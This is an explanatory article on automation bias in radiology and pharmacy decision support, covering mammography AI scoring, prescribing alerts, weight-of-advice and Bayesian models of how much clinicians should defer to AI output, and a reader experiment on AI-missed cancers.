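# Zero-weighting and automation bias in radiology and pharmacy decision support

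## What do decision-support tools do in radiology and pharmacy, and what is automation bias?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient to help with diagnosis or treatment. In radiology, it marks suspicious regions on scans and scores how suspicious they look. In prescribing and pharmacy, it fills in doses, warns of drug interactions and offers ready-made sets of orders. The first systems are more than 40 years old, and by 2017 over 90% of US hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic records with some form of decision support, according to PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer on a US patient-safety website.

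Decision-support software is usually right, but clinicians sometimes follow it when it is wrong. The cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. "Zero-weighting" has no settled technical meaning, but it suggests a possible cure, a tool that gives its output without pushing anyone towards it. Whether such a tool could exist, and whether it would benefit patients, depends a good deal on what existing tools show clinicians and when.

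### One mammogram

Screening mammography X-rays the breasts of women who have no symptoms. A standard examination has four images, two of each breast, and most examinations show nothing wrong. Johns Hopkins in Baltimore has used Transpara, a commercial AI system, in this screening since March 2024. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up in enough detail to follow one woman's images through it.

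The software searches the images for calcifications (specks of calcium that can accompany a tumour) and soft-tissue lesions, and scores each suspicious region. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* describes a newer version of Transpara in which region scores run from 1 to 100, and a look-up table converts the highest score in any view into a single score for the whole examination. The version at Johns Hopkins scores examinations from 1 to 98, with scores up to 42 classed as low risk, 43 to 74 as intermediate and 75 or more as elevated. The manufacturer chose these thresholds and expects 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the low band, 4 in the intermediate band and 167 in the elevated band.

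The radiologist then sees prompts, which are marks on the image. Transpara draws a diamond over calcifications and a circle over a soft-tissue finding, with at most two marks per view, and only where it rates the finding intermediate or elevated. Other set-ups use different thresholds. In a University of Nottingham team's eye-tracking experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software displayed every region that scored 10 or more out of 100. A lower threshold puts more marks on the screen, over both cancers and normal tissue.

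The radiologist reads the images with this output available and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. At Johns Hopkins the output is only advice. One radiologist makes the decision, and no arbitration panel reviews disagreements between radiologist and software. Recall can mean extra X-ray views, ultrasound or MRI, and for some women a biopsy. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, counted about 42 recalls, 10 biopsies and 6 cancers per 1,000 women at 12 sites in the German screening programme.

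American radiologists report the result using BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system. According to the ACR's *BI-RADS* page, the system pairs a final assessment with a specific recommendation for what to do next. The assessment categories run from 0 to 6: 0 means incomplete (more imaging needed), 1 negative, 2 benign, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious, 5 highly suggestive of cancer, and 6 cancer already confirmed by biopsy.

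Screening programmes differ in when, or whether, radiologists see the AI's results. In Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently, and a consensus conference discusses it if either finds it suspicious. The AI product that Eisemann and colleagues studied tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist. It also has a "safety net", which shows an alert only after a radiologist has judged a highly suspicious examination to be clear. The alert marks a location and prompts a second look. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the Swedish MASAI trial used AI software partly to sort examinations, so that one radiologist read those at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk. The paper also describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists never saw the AI's results. The AI acted as a third reader, and a high enough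 score sent the examination to the consensus conference regardless of the radiologists' judgements.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a positive call on someone who doesn't have the disease, and a false negative is a negative call on someone who does. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test correctly calls positive. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly calls negative. Ambinder and colleagues give the counts for 19,287 examinations of women with no breast surgery or biopsy clip on record, of whom 164 had cancer. The software can count as "positive" either the elevated band alone or the intermediate and elevated bands together:

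| What counts as positive | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed (false negatives) | Non-cancers flagged (false positives) | Non-cancers passed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated only | 81 | 83 | 514 | 18,609 | 49.4% | 97.3% |
| Intermediate or elevated | 151 | 13 | 6,812 | 12,311 | 92.1% | 64.4% |

Lowering the cut-off catches 70 more cancers but also flags 6,298 more women who don't have cancer, or about 90 extra false alarms per extra cancer. A radiologist who recalled everyone above the lower cut-off would recall more than a third of all women, which is more than any screening programme could handle. The software is therefore useful at this setting only if a radiologist dismisses most of its flags, and its design depends on their willingness to do so.

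These figures describe the software alone. Sensitivity and specificity can also describe a radiologist, or radiologists and software working together, and the numbers can be very different. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a trial that randomised nearly 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% for AI-supported screening and 73.8% for screening by two radiologists without AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

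### One prescription

After a patient's knee replacement, a doctor might open an order set, a prepared list of orders for a common situation. This one covers pain relief, physiotherapy and an anticoagulant to prevent clots in the deep veins. The ordering software suggests a dose, route and frequency for each drug. PSNet describes such defaults as typical, along with checks for allergies and interactions. If the patient also takes ibuprofen, which adds to the bleeding risk of an anticoagulant, an interaction alert appears. A dose check may compare the amount with a standard limit, and better checks account for the patient's weight or kidney function. The doctor can change the order, cancel it or override the alert.

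The order then goes to a pharmacist, who checks it against the patient's record and other medicines. Software also helps at this stage. *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, lists pharmacy dispensing systems among the places where these checks run. The pharmacist queries or approves the order. After staff prepare the medicine, a final check called dispensing verification compares the drug, strength and label with the order, often using a barcode scan. According to PSNet's summary of the evidence, order entry with decision support reliably prevents prescribing errors, but current systems do little about errors at other stages and so may not reduce overall harm from drugs.

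It is harder to establish whether an alert was correct than whether a mammogram was read correctly. A biopsy, or a year without a diagnosis, eventually shows whether a flagged breast contained a cancer. The Pharmaceutical Journal describes a child with a rare kidney disorder whose prescription for potassium chloride triggered a high-severity alert because both the daily dose and the frequency exceeded the standard maximum. But the child was losing potassium in the urine, a specialist had planned the dose, and the prescription was appropriate. The warning was wrong for this patient even though the rule worked as programmed, so a study of alerts has to specify whose judgement counts as the correct answer.

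### Automation bias and anchoring

Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, uses the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review with over 100 expert contributors, define it more loosely as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. On Mosier's definition, though, a clinician who stops looking for information shows the bias even if no contradictory information reaches her.

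The bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from the system. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pharmacist approves a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared. The Pharmaceutical Journal warns its readers that the absence of an alert does not confirm that a prescription is safe.

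The literature also uses "commission" and "omission" in other ways. PSNet applies them to the prescribing mistake itself (ordering a drug despite a known allergy, forgetting to order clot prevention after joint surgery), whether or not software was involved. In radiology, accepting a wrong "normal" tag is a borderline case. It looks like commission, because the tag is a kind of advice, but the result is a missed cancer. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review article, classifies a similar case as omission, in which an AI wrongly suggests downgrading a finding that the radiologist had assessed correctly.

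Hospital records alone rarely reveal either error. Ambinder and colleagues found 18 cancers that came to light within a year of a screening examination that the radiologist had passed as clear. In 15 of them the AI had given a low score or marked some other part of the breast. Each of the 15 could be an omission error, but the radiologist might have missed the same cancer with no software in the room. (In the remaining three the AI had marked the cancer and the radiologist did not recall the woman, which is the opposite failure.)

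Experiments get around this with a comparison condition in which the clinician works unaided. The prescribing experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared correct alerts, incorrect alerts and no decision support at all, which allows two subtractions:

- Omission effect = share of real prescribing errors that people miss when the software wrongly stays silent, minus the share they miss with no software.
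- Commission effect = share of cases in which people act on a false alert, minus the share in which they make the same mistake with no software.

*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues in Nottingham, compared each reader's performance with and without AI. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI. The final test set had 60 cases, and the team analysed the 14 where the AI had missed a cancer separately from the 14 where it had marked a normal breast. An average over all 60 could have hidden the harm from both kinds of error, since good advice on the other cases would offset it.

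Anchoring differs from automation bias, though the two often occur together. It means adjusting too little from whichever judgement came first, including the clinician's own. A radiologist who sees a score of 85 before opening the images may not lower their suspicion enough when the images look harmless. But a radiologist who has already called an examination clear may also stick to that reading when the safety net flags it. In the German study, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts that they saw. Some of the rejections may reflect anchoring and many were surely correct, but the count doesn't show which were which. An experiment can test for anchoring by varying whether people see the AI's output before or after they form their own reading. If they end up close to whichever came first, anchoring is at work. If they move towards the AI in both orders, even when it is wrong,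 automation bias is the better explanation. The standard measure of how far a person moves towards advice is called the weight of advice.

### Why clinicians defer to the software

The most common explanation for automation bias is that it saves effort. *Black Box Warning* describes people taking the path of least cognitive resistance, which frequently means accepting the output at face value. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment that supports this explanation. Among 2,784 people on an annotation task, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. They were not clinicians with a patient's safety at stake, so the experiment supports the explanation more than it shows how large the effect would be in a hospital.

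A second explanation is that people learn to trust a system that is usually correct. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says people are least likely to catch the software's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and when their shift is nearly over. Such trust could build quickly with the Johns Hopkins tool, since only 13 of 12,324 low-risk examinations involved a cancer and a radiologist who cleared them all would be wrong about once in 950. An elevated score was a false alarm about six times in seven. Working with this tool every day would plausibly teach a person to trust its low-risk scores more than its elevated ones. That matches the same paper's remark that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. It also matches the Nottingham result, where readers missed many more of the cancers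 that the AI had missed but were not misled by its false marks. The pattern is the same in pharmacy, where clinicians override alerts because so many are irrelevant but treat the absence of an alert as clearance.

Trusting the software can still be rational, since much of its purpose is to reduce the time spent on examinations that are almost never cancer. The trust causes problems only in the rare case where the software is wrong and nobody is looking. These problems could get worse with time. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced, and people who have lost some skill are less able to notice the software's mistakes.

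The third explanation, shared responsibility, has the least support. It holds that clinicians who work with a machine feel less alone with a decision and hand part of it over. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* offers this only with a "perhaps". Researchers have proposed making people more accountable for their decisions as one remedy for older kinds of automation. This gives the explanation some indirect support, since the remedy would make little sense if responsibility played no part.

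Bengio and colleagues report that the strength and duration of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, but they do not quantify the variation. They also report that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, and that making users think slowly and deliberately can counteract shortcuts such as anchoring on the first suggestion. Both findings suggest that the same algorithm, with the same sensitivity and specificity, could mislead clinicians often in one hospital and rarely in another.

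## What would it mean for a tool to give its output no weight?

"Zero-weighting" has no settled definition, and it could reasonably mean four things. A tool might display its output plainly, with no ranking, emphasis, default or instruction. The output might trigger no action, leaving the worklist and draft report unchanged. It might not be shaped by the aims of a sponsor or payer. Or it might not change the clinician's decision. A tool can meet one of these definitions and not another, so anyone who calls a product "zero-weighted" needs to specify which they mean.

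### Four meanings

When Transpara gives one region of a mammogram a score of 80, the existing design marks that region. A plainer design would list the score in ordinary type next to all the other regions' scores, in anatomical order, with no risk category. A plain order set for a knee replacement would show the available anticoagulants and their usual doses but leave the drug and dose for the doctor to fill in. The clinician could get much the same information from either version.

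Output can also change a patient's care before anyone looks at it, as high scores did in ScreenTrustCAD. A tool that triggers nothing doesn't reorder the queue, send alerts or change the report text. The strictest version is a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the software runs on real patients as they arrive. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that doesn't affect patient care or the institution's operations. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that no output should enter the medical record.

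*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS system that ran in shadow mode, and credits this design with eliminating the risk of automation bias. That is true almost by definition, since nobody can defer to a score they can't see, but it also meant that patients got no benefit from the software. Hospitals don't agree on what such a silent trial involves, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that the terminology varies and formal guidance is missing. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes a project, CANAIRI, that is writing such guidance. The project's lead would like silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI.

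Whether a tool's output is free from a sponsor's aims depends on what goes into it, however it looks on the screen. If a drug company paid to have its product included in a list of options, even a plain list would carry the company's aim, and the plainness might make that aim harder to notice. A tool can also push strongly toward an aim that most people would approve of. Penn LDI (2025), a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that changing a default in the electronic record raised 90-day prescriptions for statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) by 20 percentage points. The hospital's stated reason was that longer prescriptions help patients keep taking the drug.

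The last meaning is that the output has no effect on the clinician's decision. She might ignore a loud alert that she overrides every day, but change her decision because of a small grey number in the corner of the screen. It is therefore useful to distinguish tool-side from clinician-side zero weight, both of which are separate from commercial independence. Tool-side zero weight means that the tool presents its output without ranking, default, emphasis or directive, and triggers nothing by itself. Clinician-side zero weight means that the decision is the same as it would have been without the output. A manufacturer can build a tool that meets the first definition, but can only find out whether it meets the second by watching what clinicians do.

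### How far a clinician moves

To measure the weight of advice, psychologists ask a participant to estimate some quantity, show an estimate from another person, a group or an algorithm, and then ask for a final answer. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) gives the formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a radiologist thinks a lesion has a 20% chance of being malignant, then sees an AI estimate of 60% and revises hers to 30%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so her weight of advice is 0.25. This means her final estimate is an average that gives a quarter of the weight to the AI's estimate and three quarters to her original one. Her weight of advice would be 0 if she had stayed at 20% and 1 if she had adopted the AI's estimate.

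The weight she gives the advice would be quite ordinary. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) puts the usual mean weight on advice at between 0.2 and 0.3. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports that people place more weight on their own opinion than on an adviser's, and that more knowledgeable people discount advice more heavily. This research mostly used general estimation tasks with human advisers. If it carried over to medicine, experienced clinicians would give advice a weight closer to zero than novices would, whatever the display looked like.

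The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. Himmelstein and Budescu model each person as declining the advice, adopting it or compromising. Suppose the AI wrongly gives a benign lesion a 60% chance of malignancy. Each of 100 radiologists starts at 20% and orders a biopsy above 50%. If all 100 compromise at 30%, nobody orders one. If 75 decline the advice and 25 adopt it, there are 25 unnecessary biopsies, although the average weight is 0.25 in both cases.

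The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. It is also unreliable when the two are close. A radiologist who starts at 20%, sees 21% and ends at 24% has a weight of 4, which may mean only that her hand slipped on the slider. In one analysis, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops cases where the gap between the advice and the first estimate was under five units, then sets weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. It also fits a single weight to many cases at once, which makes each case's influence proportional to the square of its gap, so a 40-point gap counts 16 times as much as a 10-point gap. Both methods lose information. Setting negative weights to 0, for example, hides anyone who distrusts the software enough to move away from its advice.

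The scale is a further problem for rare diseases. If a screening radiologist starts at 1%, the AI gives 50%, and she ends at 10%, the formula gives a weight of only 0.18. But her odds have risen elevenfold, and on a log-odds scale she has moved slightly more than halfway to the AI's estimate. Both figures are correct, but someone who reports only the first could easily conclude that radiologists ignore advice when they have responded strongly to it.

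Many clinical decisions aren't numerical. A pharmacist approves an order or queries it, and a radiologist recalls a woman or doesn't. For these, researchers have to count how often clinicians change their decision, which is a cruder measure because a clinician's confidence can shift a lot without changing her decision.

### How far a clinician should move

Weight of advice describes what people do. Whether 0.25 is too much or too little depends on how good the advice is, and Bayes' rule gives the standard benchmark. It works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

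odds after the output = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the output appears in diseased cases with how often it appears in healthy ones. If a tool either flags a lesion or doesn't, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, it flags 90% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. The radiologist's 20% probability is equivalent to odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 2.25, or a probability of about 69%. If the tool doesn't flag the lesion, the ratio is one ninth and her 20% should fall to about 3%.

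Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, turn this into a model of imperfect clinicians by taking logarithms and adding two weights:

log odds after = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from own information)

A perfect Bayesian has b and d both equal to 1. In this model, automation bias means that b is larger than d, so the clinician overweights the AI relative to her own information. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d. A radiologist who gave her own information full weight and moved only from 20% to 30% on seeing the flag would have a b of about 0.25, which is a lot of neglect for a tool this accurate. (This matches her weight of advice only by coincidence, because the two measures use different scales.) Clinician-side zero weight on every case means a b of 0.

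The benchmark assumes that she knows how accurate the tool is on patients like this one, but often she doesn't. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that there is then no unique Bayesian answer, because the right response depends on what she assumes about the tool. They asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs how likely people were to be over 21, and then showed them an AI recommendation that gave only the more likely answer. On average, participants barely moved when the recommendation confirmed what they already strongly believed. After an "over 21" recommendation, they were estimated to stop updating once their first estimate of the probability that the person was over 21 reached 62%. With a tool as accurate as the one in the example, someone at 80% ought to go to about 97%. So people may give an output close to zero weight simply because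 they agree with it, although fewer than half of the participants met the study's criteria for such a cut-off.

The bigger assumption in the jump from 20% to 69% is that the AI's errors are independent of the radiologist's. Usually both are looking at the same image. If a benign lesion has the ragged edge that worries radiologists, it may well worry the software too. What she needs is the likelihood ratio among lesions that already look this suspicious to her. The table holds the tool's flag rate at 90% for malignant lesions of that kind and varies it for benign ones:

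| Share of benign, suspicious-looking lesions that the AI also flags | Likelihood ratio | Where 20% should go after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 9 | 69% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% |

In the bottom row, the flag is equally common whether or not the lesion is malignant, so she should ignore it. More generally, zero is the right weight only when the output adds nothing to the information the reader has already used. In Bayesian terms, this means the output has a likelihood ratio of 1 given that information.

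*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory around this point. It defines the marginal value of an AI as the most it could improve a decision beyond what the human already knows. Its overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If the software draws on ten cues and the radiologist already has eight of them, the coefficient is 0.8. The paper puts the marginal value near zero for an AI that summarises the same X-ray the expert is reading.

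At the other extreme, they consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI that each catch 70% of cases, wrongly flag 1% of healthy people and draw on separate evidence. A positive call from either one makes the disease only 6.5% likely, but positive calls from both make it 83.1% likely, so the doctor should raise her estimate sharply when the AI agrees with her. The weight of advice can't measure that change, because her first estimate and the AI's advice are both 6.5% and the formula divides by zero.

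High overlap is dangerous for a clinician who doesn't notice it. If she treats the AI as an independent second opinion in the bottom row of the table, her estimate rises to 69% when it should stay at 20%, because she has counted the same ragged edge twice. Amin and colleagues show that the benefit of assistance equals its marginal value minus a penalty for misusing the output, and the penalty can exceed the value. In their model, people who always double-count do worse with a weak AI than alone once the overlap is moderate, so it is better to hide the output from them. A perfect Bayesian would never do worse with the AI, since she could always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues similarly find that a clinician who only underweights the AI still does better than if she gave it no weight, while one who neglects the overlap can do worse.

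An AI that reads the same X-ray as a radiologist seems to add more than almost nothing, because the radiologist may overlook something on the image, such as a cluster of calcifications. The higher sensitivity of AI-supported screening in MASAI would be hard to explain if the software only repeated what readers had already seen. Radiologists also usually have information that the software lacks. The AI that Agarwal and colleagues tested was given only the chest X-ray. In their example, an opacity could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough in the patient's history points towards pneumonia, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely. The overlap between what the radiologist and the AI use is therefore likely to be partial, and the right weight for the AI's output is likely to be somewhere between zero and what the accuracy figures alone would suggest.

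A tool's output can also deserve zero weight because the tool doesn't work. *The silent trial* followed a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC (the chance that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one) fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. A doctor who trusted the development figure would have given substantial weight to uninformative output. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed since development. After corrections, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

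A clinician may correctly change her belief after seeing a tool's output and still make the same decision. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, a clinician acts when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, she should recall any patient whose chance of cancer is above about 5%. If a patient's chance is 20% before the clinician sees the tool's output, she would recall the patient anyway, and a flag that raises the chance to 69% doesn't change the decision. If the same tool raises no flag, the chance falls to 3% and the decision is reversed. An unchanged decision on one patient is therefore weak evidence that a clinician gave the tool no weight, and only a run of cases can show it.

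### Can a display be neutral?

The idea that a tool can give its output no weight faces an older objection from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They define a nudge as any feature of how choices are arranged that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Their opening example is a school cafeteria whose manager finds that moving food around can change how much of an item children take by as much as 25%. She could try to be neutral by arranging the food at random, but then children at some schools would eat worse than at others. She could try to copy what children would choose on their own, but no such choice exists, because what they choose depends on the arrangement. Since the food has to be arranged somehow, Thaler and Sunstein conclude that no design is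 neutral.

They also describe a nudge as something that a perfectly rational agent would ignore, which separates nudging from informing. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 9 should raise a radiologist's probability estimate from 20% to 69% however it looks on the screen. If a red circle raises her estimate to 80% where a plain sentence would raise it to 69%, only the extra 11 points are a nudge. A tool that didn't nudge could therefore still change many decisions. Even perfect tool-side zero weight would not produce clinician-side zero weight, and clinicians should give a good tool's output some weight.

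The cafeteria argument holds up well even for the designs that look most neutral. Software that marks regions needs a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off at Johns Hopkins finds more cancers but marks many more healthy women, so whoever sets it has to judge how bad each kind of error is before the radiologist starts reading. The manufacturer expects about 4 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the intermediate band, so by the rule above, acting on that band makes sense only if a miss does at least about 250 times as much harm as acting does. That is easy to accept when acting means taking a second look and much harder when it means a recall.

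Showing every score with no cut-off avoids that judgement, but the scores can then be misread. A score of 60 falls in the intermediate band, where the expected rate of cancer is about 0.4%. A radiologist who sees only "60" on a scale that ends at 98 might understandably think the risk is closer to 60%.

Order works the same way, because a list of anticoagulants has to start with one of them. Alphabetical order gives the same drug the top place every time, even though it seems impartial. Shuffling the list for each patient spreads the advantage evenly among the drugs, which would stop a manufacturer from buying the top place. But shuffling doesn't help a patient whose doctor picks whichever drug comes first, and a doctor who has learned where to find a drug may select the wrong one by habit.

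What a blank screen means depends on whether the clinician knows that the software is running. With the lower cut-off at Johns Hopkins, the absence of a flag reduces the odds of cancer to about one eighth of what they were before. If the software has crashed, the screen looks the same, but the missing flag is not evidence either way. In prescribing, an empty dose field removes the influence of a default but leaves the doctor to rely on memory, so it may replace one kind of error with another. Only a tool that clinicians cannot see and do not rely on, as in the silent trial, avoids the problem.

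Thaler and Sunstein are right that no visible display is free of influence, but some displays may influence people more than others, and designers routinely work on that assumption. Kovach and colleagues, for example, gave participants a slider with no preset value to reduce anchoring. The slider's two ends may still influence people, but probably less than a starting value of 80% would. The practical question is how much a given display influences clinicians, which an experiment can measure by comparing their readings with unaided readings of the same cases.

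Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' predictions with and without AI. In one design, each radiologist read 60 patients' cases under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with clinical history, with AI, and with both. The sessions were at least two weeks apart so that the radiologists would forget their earlier answers. To check that they had forgotten, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether predictions moved towards the AI's only when it was on the screen in that session, and they did. In another design, radiologists read every case unaided first and then with AI. This prevented memory of the AI's result from affecting the unaided reading, but it mixed the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look. Writing down a first estimate may also change how people respond to advice. Himmelstein and Budescu study this problem in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief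 Change*.

Comparing aided radiologists with an unaided baseline measures the combined effect of the information and its presentation, so isolating the nudge requires a third condition. Suppose, for illustration, that radiologists recall 5 of 100 healthy women unaided, 8 when they see the AI's findings in plain text, and 14 when they see the same findings as red circles. Wrong information accounts for 3 extra recalls and the circles for another 6. The same comparison on women with cancer might show that the circles also help radiologists find tumours they would miss with plain text.

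The baseline is not perfectly neutral either. Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists report their unaided estimates on a slider divided into six labelled intervals, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", and different labels might have produced different answers. But this matters less in a hospital than in a cafeteria, because a biopsy can often settle whether a woman had cancer, while a cafeteria manager cannot establish what children really want. Researchers can therefore count the errors under each display, including the unaided one, without deciding which one shows the clinician's true judgement.

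## What do radiologists do when the AI is wrong?

The Nottingham eye-tracking experiment shows fairly directly how wrong AI output affects readers' judgement. Taib and colleagues published the full results in *Radiology* in July 2026. When the AI missed a cancer, readers missed it much more often than they had alone. When the AI raised a false alarm, they recalled fewer healthy women than they had alone, whereas automation bias would have led them to recall more.

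### Missed cancers and false alarms

The AI, a commercial product from Lunit, had missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. On those cases, the median reader found 71% of the cancers (10) unaided in the first session and 39% (five or six) with AI in the second. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes the gap as 32 percent, but it is 32 percentage points, a relative drop of nearly half.

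In another 14 cases, the AI had marked something in a breast that proved healthy over three years of follow-up. The median reader correctly cleared three of the 14 women when reading alone (21% specificity) and five or six when she could see the AI's marks (39%).

A reader who always followed the software would have done worse on both sets, missing the cancers it missed and recalling the women it wrongly marked. These readers recalled fewer women in both sets. Taib and colleagues suggest that readers may be able to dismiss false marks. This is plausible because a mark gives an experienced reader a specific spot to examine and reject.

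But the readers may also have been following the AI's scores. AuntMinnie reproduces one healthy woman's images, on which the AI placed three marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when reading unaided, but only two did with the AI. The case counts as a false alarm only because the display threshold was as low as 10, and a reader already worried about the breast could easily have taken a score of 35 as reassurance. If so, some of the improvement in specificity came from readers deferring to the AI, though the tally counts it as resistance.

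The median reader with AI still recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women, so Hall is too generous in concluding that radiologists maintained good specificity and that false-positive prompts therefore pose comparatively little risk. Mild false alarms didn't make readers worse on these cases, but the experiment doesn't show how readers would respond to a false mark with a score of 90.

### What the design can support

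All ten readers worked unaided first and with AI second, so any other change over the six weeks between sessions would look like an effect of the AI. Practice and memory should have helped readers find cancers the second time, so neither explains the fall in sensitivity. A growing reluctance to recall women could explain it and would also raise specificity. If half the readers had started with the AI, a change like that would have roughly cancelled out.

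The AI may have influenced the readers anyway. Between sessions, the median reader's recall rate fell by about 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI had missed and about 18 points on the healthy breasts it had marked. Readers had recalled a similar share of both sets unaided (71% and 79%), so a general reluctance to recall should have reduced both by similar amounts. With 14 cases in each set, this evidence is suggestive at best.

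*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports another experiment with the same combination of results. AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut the mean reading time from 21 seconds to 13. When reading without AI, the radiologists in that experiment had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. Radiologists seem to recall women for further tests far more readily in a test set that contains many cancers than at work.

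This probably affected the Nottingham readers too. Two thirds of their cases were cancers, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in the German screening programme. Their specificity without AI was 21%, far too low for a clinic. It was this low partly because the team had picked healthy breasts that fooled the software and presumably looked odd to people too. Some of the improvement with AI may therefore come from readers moving back towards their ordinary habits.

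The bias could be worse in real screening. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard vision researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that readers miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. A reader who expects one cancer in 150 women may search less carefully than one who has just seen several in a row, and may more readily accept that an unmarked breast is clear.

The 32-point loss doesn't by itself prove that readers trusted the AI too much, because it was measured on 14 hand-picked cases where the AI was wrong. Any reader who gives the AI some weight will do worse on such cases, even if that weight is exactly what Bayes' rule recommends.

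In this test set, however, the right weight for the AI's result was close to zero. The AI correctly detected 26 of the 40 cancers (65%) but wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women (70%), so a positive result had a likelihood ratio of about 0.93 and carried almost no information. The readers could hardly have worked this out without being given the answers during the test. They seem to have applied a reasonable expectation about AI to a test where it didn't hold.

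How much such errors would reduce a screening programme's sensitivity depends heavily on how often the AI misses cancers. At Johns Hopkins, 13 of 164 cancers fell below the lower cut-off, where the software places no mark. If readers lost 32 points of sensitivity on those 13 and none on the rest, overall sensitivity would fall by about 2.5 points. If the software marked only elevated findings, it would leave 83 cancers unmarked and the loss would be about 16 points. These estimates are rough because they use a result from different software, and radiologists would probably put less trust in a tool that missed half of all cancers. They also leave out any gains on the cancers that the AI does mark. In the MASAI screening trial, such gains evidently outweighed the losses.

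Taib and colleagues want vendors to set thresholds that minimise missed cancers without increasing the number of prompts. Those aims conflict for any given algorithm, because lower thresholds add prompts. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The prompts may not account for all nine extra seconds, because images with four suspicious regions would probably take longer to read even without AI.

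The team also acknowledged that it had tested only one vendor's software, that only six cases were healthy breasts the AI had correctly left unflagged, and that the readers had little experience with AI. More experience could change the results in either direction. Readers might learn where the software fails, or they might see so few failures that they stop checking.

### Where the readers looked

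Eye-tracking cameras recorded fixations, the moments when a reader's gaze rests on one part of an image. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the healthy breasts that the AI wrongly marked, fixations were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56 without.

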